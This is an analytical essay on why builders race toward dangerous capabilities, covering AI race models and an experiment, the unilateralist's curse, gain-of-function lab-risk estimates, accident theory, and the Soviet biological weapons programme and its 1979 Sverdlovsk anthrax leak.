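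In *Racing to Ruin*, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm continues in the hope that the other will give up first. Knowing that a rival has stopped may therefore allow a builder to stop too, although knowing how capable a rival is may push the leading builder to cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

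*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. A company that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning, but bears only part of the danger it adds. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

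The racing figures are inputs to this model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan tuned the strength of competition until racing companies would use half of their computing power for research, as the scenario requires. The 69 months follow from further assumptions, most importantly that safety researchers keep learning while capability research slows. If they learned nothing in the extra time, going slower would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems. Under Gan's assumptions, extra time reduces the risk more than extra computing power for safety does. If companies kept racing, the risk would be 54 per cent even if each had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety instead of a twentieth.

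Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 formula seems to imply the opposite, since a lead of zero leaves no room for safety. The results differ because a team level with its rival in their model can still win by cutting corners, whereas Gan's companies share every advance and cannot get ahead. Actual publication is late and incomplete, so it would probably have some of both effects.

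*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds, as Armstrong and colleagues do, that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Above a critical market size, firms in the paper's model race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Presumably they race because a firm that stayed out would still be exposed to its rivals' failures but would have no chance of winning.

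Some scholars go further and argue that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, defeats its own purpose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three bad outcomes for a country that enters: a rival wins, the race leads to war, or everyone loses control of the AI. It cites a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman whose title calls such a race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, which is the usual reason for racing, then a rival has a strong motive to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control.

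This argument is probably weakest on the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons for doubt, since both leading countries have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The argument about control also has a gap, since a rival's AI could get out of control even if the government abstained. The argument is much stronger if the rival would also hold back, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already concluded, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because cooperation and perhaps some deterrence could bring most of the same benefits at much less risk. That conclusion fails if cooperation is not achievable.

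### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push firms to be more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may face penalties or damage to its reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers these costs and can take business from the others, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees do not cover all the benefit that its safety work brings to others.

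Tsoy analyzes only errors with modest effects and excludes catastrophic risks. In this market, a firm that skimps on safety bears the harm from an accident while it is still competing, so carelessness is a disadvantage. In the 2013 race model, the disaster comes after the winner has been decided and harms everyone equally. A frontier AI company can be in both situations at once. It may work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting customers and still rush tests for dangers that no customer would notice.

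### How people behave in an experimental race

Models assume that builders calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a small race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half.

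Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

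At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for someone who always did. At 90 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 units each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

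Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group only after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. That group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

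The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they chose what to test after seeing some of the results. Some comparisons will look significant by chance if enough are tried, so exploratory findings are best treated as hypotheses for a new experiment.

The clearest pattern was that participants chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so. In the two most detailed regressions, this raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9 for a participant who had just played Safe and was at about the average position in the race. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the link may therefore come from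 pairs that settled into risky play rather than from players reacting to each other round by round.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was significant in only one of the two detailed regressions, and barely (*p* = 0.048). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Participants who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more later, though this link was only marginally significant after controlling for the rest of the race.

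This kind of experiment can show that people sometimes match a competitor's risk-taking even when it costs them money, but not how much competition adds to risk, because every participant had a rival. Matching an opponent's last move is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that have no race, so the pattern may have little to do with racing.

The stakes in the experiment differ from real ones in kind as well as size. The setback hit only players who won or tied, so a participant could escape it by losing, which nobody could do in an AI disaster or a war. Companies and states also have lawyers, advisers, reputations and years to think. The experiment does not show whether they would be more careful than its participants for those reasons, or less careful because the people who decide do not bear most of the harm.

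### When every builder means well

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a race without enmity is perfectly safe, because a team that does not mind losing has no reason to cut corners. But builders can also do harm by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take some step alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, it still happens if even one actor wrongly thinks otherwise. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for the group, and the group takes such steps too often, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

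Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. With twenty laboratories it is 64 per cent. In general, with *N* actors and a probability *p* that each makes the mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Laboratories that rely on the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always erred together, the chance would be only 5 per cent.

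In one of the paper's examples, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and each had kept the secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, and that exposing this secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to tell whether publishing was a mistake, but nobody else's caution could prevent the publication.

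One remedy they propose is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, although this may be impossible if the information itself is dangerous. Another is for each actor to correct its own judgement by asking how good the step would look if everyone else had decided against it, since its own decision matters only in that case. In their example, where the true value and each actor's error both vary with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four.

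The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group, by following existing laws and customs or by holding a majority vote. An actor who cannot hold a vote can imagine one and act only if a majority would probably agree. Actors who disagree with the group are to "comply in action, defy in thought". This remedy works only if everyone follows it, and a country determined to go ahead can ignore the vote.

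Competition makes each of these remedies harder to use. Rivals have reason to hide their data, and a company that waits for a majority may lose its lead. Once the most optimistic builder has started, even those who judged the project too dangerous may join in to avoid falling behind.

The curse has the opposite effect when any one actor can block a step. If ten states must all ratify a worthwhile treaty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 40 per cent of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore prevents rash steps but also blocks useful ones, including agreements to slow down.

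Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that past scholars were often too deferential to authority, so some rashness may have done good by offsetting this. Neither side has a count of unilateral actions that would settle the matter. For dangerous capabilities, the case for waiting is stronger than the general record suggests, because a builder who waits can usually act later, while a published weapon design or a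 released pathogen cannot be taken back.

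## Why do builders believe they can keep control?

In 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, separately showed that bird flu could become contagious between mammals. The virus, H5N1, had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed between people. Both groups altered it until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such research is disputed when it makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, as theirs did.

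According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, both laboratories wanted to find genetic markers of spread between mammals so that health authorities could watch for them in wild viruses. The results also bore on whether H5N1 was a major pandemic threat, which some flu experts had doubted.

Fouchier called the virus he had created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Just over three years later, he calculated that his laboratory would let such a virus spread less than once in 33 billion years. Both statements can be true, since a very dangerous virus may be very well contained, but the second depends entirely on how accurately he could estimate his own control.

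### Two estimates of one risk

Fouchier was answering two American public-health researchers who supported a pause in federal funding for such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities:

1. The chance that a worker catches the virus. American laboratories licensed to hold dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
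2. The chance that the infection then spreads worldwide. A simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, had suggested 10 to 20 per cent, and simpler models gave 5 to 60 per cent.
3. The number of deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, then about 7 billion, and the new virus might kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected.

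The first two give a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the death toll of such a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. The "2 million" is probably a mistake for 20 million, because they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, and a 0.01 per cent chance of 2 million deaths would give only 200.

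They also estimate the infection rate from a second source, which recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work at laboratories of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or about 1 per cent per full-time worker-year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, this is about fifty times the first rate, so even the infection rate the critics start from is very uncertain.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that national averages ignore the precautions at his own laboratory. Staff there handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, and work in pairs when they handle animals. They are vaccinated against H5N1, take antiviral drugs after any incident, and go into quarantine if they may have been exposed. He put numbers on these measures and multiplied them. The table converts his per-person result to a figure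 for a laboratory with ten staff, like his.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Cuts the risk by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | 4, of any kind | Fewer than 1, viruses only | 4 |
| People with access | Average laboratory, about 34 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed | 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9 |
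| Antiviral drugs | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | No adjustment | Assumed | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | About 1 contact instead of 100 | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people | No adjustment | Assumed | 2 |
| **Chance of escape and spread per laboratory-year** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **About 40 million** |

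The factors in the first five rows make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and those in the next three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. Fouchier's arithmetic is correct. He admits that nobody has measured how much his facility's equipment and training help, and says he assumes they reduce the risk at least tenfold. He also thought the death toll was unrealistically high, since a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people and many mild human cases of H5N1 may have gone uncounted.

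### What the multiplication leaves out

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every row of Fouchier's calculation. Seeing no viral infections does not show that the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no events in *n* years is compatible with an annual rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 0.15 per cent, only slightly below the 0.2 per cent they had started from. Many workers in the data behind the original figure were already vaccinated or had prompt treatment, so Fouchier counted those protections twice. From clinical data, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccines and drugs together would cut an infected worker's contagiousness by a factor of five to eight, rather than 100.

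Their most damaging objection is that several safeguards depend on somebody noticing the accident. A worker who does not know she is infected will not take drugs or go into quarantine. Fouchier multiplied the safeguards' effects together as if they were independent, but one missed exposure disables several at once.

A rough calculation shows how much unnoticed infections matter. It accepts Fouchier's decision to count only viruses and his estimate of his facility's tenfold benefit, and it assumes that drugs and quarantine stop every infection that anyone notices. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the risk is between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 340,000 per laboratory-year. That is 400 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but about 100,000 times higher than Fouchier's. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of death tolls, the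 expected number of deaths would be 4 to 4,700 per laboratory-year.

The calculation itself may also be wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite an argument by Toby Ord and colleagues that when a model yields a tiny probability, the chance of an error in the model can matter more than the probability itself. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning is badly mistaken, and that the true risk in that case is 0.01 per cent. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is at least 3,000 times his estimate of once in 33 billion years. Nobody can be sure enough of a safety analysis to justify an estimate that low.

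Fouchier's doubts about ferrets also weaken his case for the research. If only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health authorities who used the resulting markers to identify threatening wild viruses would be wrong at least three times in four. Fouchier anticipated this objection, arguing that ferrets can still teach virologists how flu spreads through the air, as mice teach immunologists about immunity. His argument supports the experiments as basic science but does little to support their use as a warning system.

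Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is probably too high for Fouchier's laboratory. None of the four infections it was based on involved a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby also agreed that an assessment should give some credit for his extra precautions, but they wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

### The official assessment and the accident record

The NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, 1.1 million dollars for a 1,001-page independent assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande's summary for the government's advisers, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), reported that natural bird flu spreads too poorly between people to cause a human pandemic, so making it more transmissible can significantly increase the risk. A flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5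 per cent of those infected would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. But only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

Gryphon did not settle which of the two estimates was closer. The NIH had asked for an absolute risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that too much data was missing, so they could only compare modified viruses with natural ones. They had to take most of their human error rates from aerospace and nuclear power, and human error was the largest part of the risk in their model. For instance, a worker was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan than the fan was to fail.

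Human error is also common in accident reports. Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"*, blamed it for 79 per cent of 749 incidents at licensed American laboratories and 67 per cent of 128 incidents in a separate set of NIH reports. Klotz is a critic of this research and classified the incidents himself, but most of the errors were ordinary, such as needle pricks and spills. The NIH reports also included eleven infections that laboratories had missed or failed to report at the time. The cause of eight is unknown, so assuming that staff notice nine infections in ten may be too optimistic.

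*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), counted 712 cases up to 2024. Both are minimum counts because few countries require laboratories to report accidents, as Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* points out. The counts can't be converted into an infection rate because nobody knows how many hours people worked in laboratories over the same periods.

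Some escapes caused disease outside the laboratory. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes how foot-and-mouth disease virus leaked from a damaged drain at a British site in 2007 and started an outbreak. In Lanzhou, China, expired disinfectant allowed *Brucella* bacteria to escape into the air in 2019, and health officials had counted 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020.

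Most accidents end far better. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, the American licensing scheme, received 273 reports of releases from its 230 registered institutions, counting any worker exposure as a release. None made anybody ill. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found no illness or outbreak in the literature that had definitively come from this kind of gain-of-function research. Some sources raised the possibility that COVID-19 had, and one of the eight experts the auditors interviewed believed it had "beyond a reasonable doubt".

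This record is consistent with a low risk of disaster in any one year, but it cannot show whether that risk is one in a million or one in a billion. When builders lack direct evidence, their confidence depends on a more general belief about whether good organisations can prevent rare disasters.

### Can an organisation be safe enough?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that builders cannot keep control of some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways designers and operators do not foresee. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly, or with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. In such systems, small failures that would be harmless alone sometimes combine into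 a serious accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and to restrict research on recombinant DNA.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, have people check one another's work, learn from small mistakes, and let junior staff stop an operation when they see a problem. High-reliability theory, which grew from this research, holds that organisations with these habits can run hazardous technologies with very few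 serious failures.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This looked like a hard case for Perrow, because the weapons had never caused an accidental war or nuclear explosion. Sagan searched military records for near-accidents and found many more than the lack of accidents would suggest. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that was probably a bear and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters, thinking war had begun, prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

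Sagan also found a safeguard that had become a hazard. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, where the United States had an early-warning radar. The bomber was there to watch the base, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack or just a broken cable. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which is what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

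Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better than high-reliability theory did. He also found that military organisations learned less from their mistakes than that theory predicts, because secrecy and fear of blame led people to hide or excuse what had gone wrong. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations succeed and had never promised that accidents could be eliminated.

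The near-accidents can support either side. Somebody stopped the fighters, so a defender of the system can say its layers of protection worked. Sagan's evidence is stronger on how failures can combine in ways nobody planned for than on how likely war was. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence too. By the rule Lipsitch and Inglesby used, 45 years without an accidental nuclear war exclude only annual risks above about 7 per cent.

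Three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 fit Perrow's idea of a normal accident better than needle pricks and spills do, since those have simple causes and training can reduce them. CDC staff sent out material that they wrongly believed to be free of live anthrax, Ebola or dangerous bird flu. The CDC's own cabinets and filters could not protect workers elsewhere, who handled the material without the protection it required. In the flu case, staff had contaminated a mild strain with H5N1, and only the laboratory that received it discovered the mistake.

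Laboratories also lack much of what makes an aircraft carrier's crew reliable. A bad landing is immediately obvious, whereas an infection may take days to appear and may never be traced to a cause. After an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people, investigators found that another airline's crew had nearly crashed for the same reason weeks earlier, and that the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The government then set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, and the accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Ritterson and Casagrande, who describe this history, wrote in 2017 that American high-containment laboratories had no comparable system.

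### Illusions of control

Psychologists have found that people sometimes believe they control outcomes that depend on chance. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer described selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some chose their ticket, while others were handed one. Those who chose later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell their ticket, while the others wanted $1.96, although choosing did not improve anyone's odds. In another study published that year, Langer and Jane Roth had students predict coin tosses and rigged the results. Students who were mostly right at the start thought they were better at predicting than students with the same total score whose successes came later. After several years without an accident, a laboratory's staff could mistake luck for skill in the same way.

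Later work makes the effect look less general. A high asking price for a lottery ticket may reflect attachment to the ticket rather than a belief in control. Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce the lottery result in 1995. A 1996 meta-analysis by Paul Presson and Victor Benassi did find an effect across dozens of experiments, but few of these had measured beliefs about control directly. In 2011 Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore varied how much control people really had, and found that participants overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. A virologist working behind an airtight cabinet has a great deal of real control, so these experiments do not establish whether she is likely to overestimate or underestimate it.

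Research on optimism has a similar weakness. Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students in 1980 to compare their chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average they thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to others, especially events they considered controllable. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that unbiased people could produce much of this pattern. If 5 per cent of people will get a disease and the rest have almost no risk, most people are right to call themselves safer than average. Most laboratories would likewise be right to call themselves less likely than average to start a pandemic, since almost none ever will.

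None of these experiments tested scientists judging their own safeguards. They make it plausible that such scientists are overconfident, but they are a poor reason to dismiss Fouchier's estimate, and the gaps in his calculation are a much better one.

### Do builders know their safeguards best?

Builders know things that critics cannot learn from national statistics. Fouchier could report that his staff's antibody levels averaged 987, when 40 is usually considered protective against seasonal flu. Gryphon's analysts relied on researchers for the details of experiments because nobody else had them. The analysts also saw some laboratories with a strong safety culture and good practices unknown elsewhere.

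But staff who understand how a safeguard should work may still not know how often it fails, because one laboratory sees too few accidents to measure a rare failure. The CDC knew its own procedures too, and was among the most respected laboratories in the world. Builders also have reasons to look for reassuring numbers. Fouchier disclosed that he had funding for this research and held a patent on a related technique. His calculation left out theft and deliberate release, which are also failures of control. Casagrande estimated that the risk from theft would match the risk from accidents if somebody covertly infected a member of the public with a stolen virus once every 50 to 200 years.

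The unilateralist's curse makes the problem worse, because the laboratories that most overrate their safeguards are the most likely to go ahead. Even if builders judge their safeguards accurately on average, those doing the most dangerous work may be overconfident.

It makes sense for builders to describe their safeguards and for people with no stake in the work to estimate how often those safeguards fail, using incidents pooled from many laboratories. Outsiders still lack much of the information they would need to do this. GAO found in January 2026 that the US health department did not always publish key information on how it assesses the risks of the pathogen research it funds.

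## Why are dangerous capabilities built again after control has failed?

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was making biological weapons. Seven years earlier, the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet government kept the programme going despite the treaty and the leak, until the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

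### Why the Soviet Union broke the treaty

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty against them. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the very end of 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972.

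Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but managed a secret programme code-named Ferment. The programme aimed to engineer pathogens that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven plants were ready to start making biological agents if war with the United States seemed near, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the staff at 65,000.

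People inside the programme heard that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy head, described his first security briefing in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). An officer told him that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the United States had signed it too, but "we believe the Americans are lying". Alibek believed him. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, saw that they no longer made biological weapons, and soon afterwards left Biopreparat, which suggests that his belief had been sincere.

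American officials had encouraged the same belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 renunciation, they had a double agent report that a secret American programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of these messages until early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year.

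Historians disagree about how much difference the deception made. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme (quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, after interviewing former officials and senior weapons scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if Soviet leaders would have violated the treaty anyway but made more anthrax because they thought the Americans were making it. The Soviet documents that Leitenberg obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. It is more telling that Soviet intelligence never found an American programme in two decades of looking, and that this did not change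 the Soviet programme.

Some senior scientists wanted the programme for reasons of their own. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapons, much as Homi Bhabha had lobbied for an Indian bomb. Military money then paid for modern laboratories in a country where Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics had held the field back for decades. Igor Domaradskij, who helped to plan the genetic work, later judged that it had achieved little for the enormous sums it cost. Leitenberg found that the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of strains without genetic modification, which supports Domaradskij's judgement.

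The armed forces and arms-production officials also had staff, budgets and plants to protect, which best explains why the programme lasted. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed, and his own officers habitually lied to him about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts.

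The Soviet Union could cheat for so long because the parties had no way to verify one another's compliance. This doesn't explain why it wanted to cheat, although the lack of verification may also have made cheating more attractive. If one side keeps a treaty that nobody can check, the other can become the only one with the weapon.

### The Sverdlovsk leak

Alibek heard from colleagues that the accident began when workers removed a clogged air filter without noting it in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a replacement. He dates the leak to a Friday, but the wind and the victims' movements point to the following Monday.

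Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples. In 1993 they and American colleagues published findings from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had found the story about meat plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, he, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues went to Sverdlovsk and asked survivors and bereaved families where each victim had been at the time. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reported that most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city, in line with that Monday's wind. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. They estimated that the laboratory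 had probably released less than a gram of spores.

The American government had concluded much earlier that the anthrax came from a weapons facility, but it could not force an inspection. Under the treaty, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The deaths did not end the programme, largely because the Soviet government could not admit their cause without admitting that it had broken the treaty. The programme therefore never faced a public inquiry, and the people who might have objected did not know what had happened. In response to the accident, the leaders moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat plant in a thinly populated part of Kazakhstan, where Alibek took charge in 1983. This put fewer people at risk from any future leak, but it also gave Biopreparat a much larger factory.

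### Russia's programme today

Foreign aid helped convert many of the civilian facilities after 1992, and visitors could check that the new work there was legitimate. Three Ministry of Defence laboratories have never opened to outsiders. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British inspectors into its military sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

In its April compliance report, the State Department (2025) said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. It judged that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. The evidence it made public only partly supports this conclusion. Russia is renovating a former weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, has criminalised disclosures about the Soviet programme, and reports "nothing new to declare" each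 year under the treaty's voluntary exchange of information. A country hiding an offensive programme would behave like this, but so might one that is secretive about its defences. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the commander of the Sergiyev Posad site has called it the backbone of Russia's biological defence.

Russia denies having any illegal programme. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that in 2021 the Russian foreign ministry dismissed that year's American report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious than the State Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes them as calling the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and they allowed that it might be better than people feared.

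Without inspections, an outsider can hardly tell a true accusation from a false one. In May 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, according to *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an essay from the Russian International Affairs Council. The essay argues that the Biological Weapons Convention is becoming an arena for political accusations because it lacks verification. A month later, an American intelligence release about overseas laboratories included two slides from a Russian disinformation briefing, and Russian state media eagerly promoted the release, according to the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026). Compliance and verification were still on the agenda for the convention's working group meeting due in August (CBW Events, 2026).

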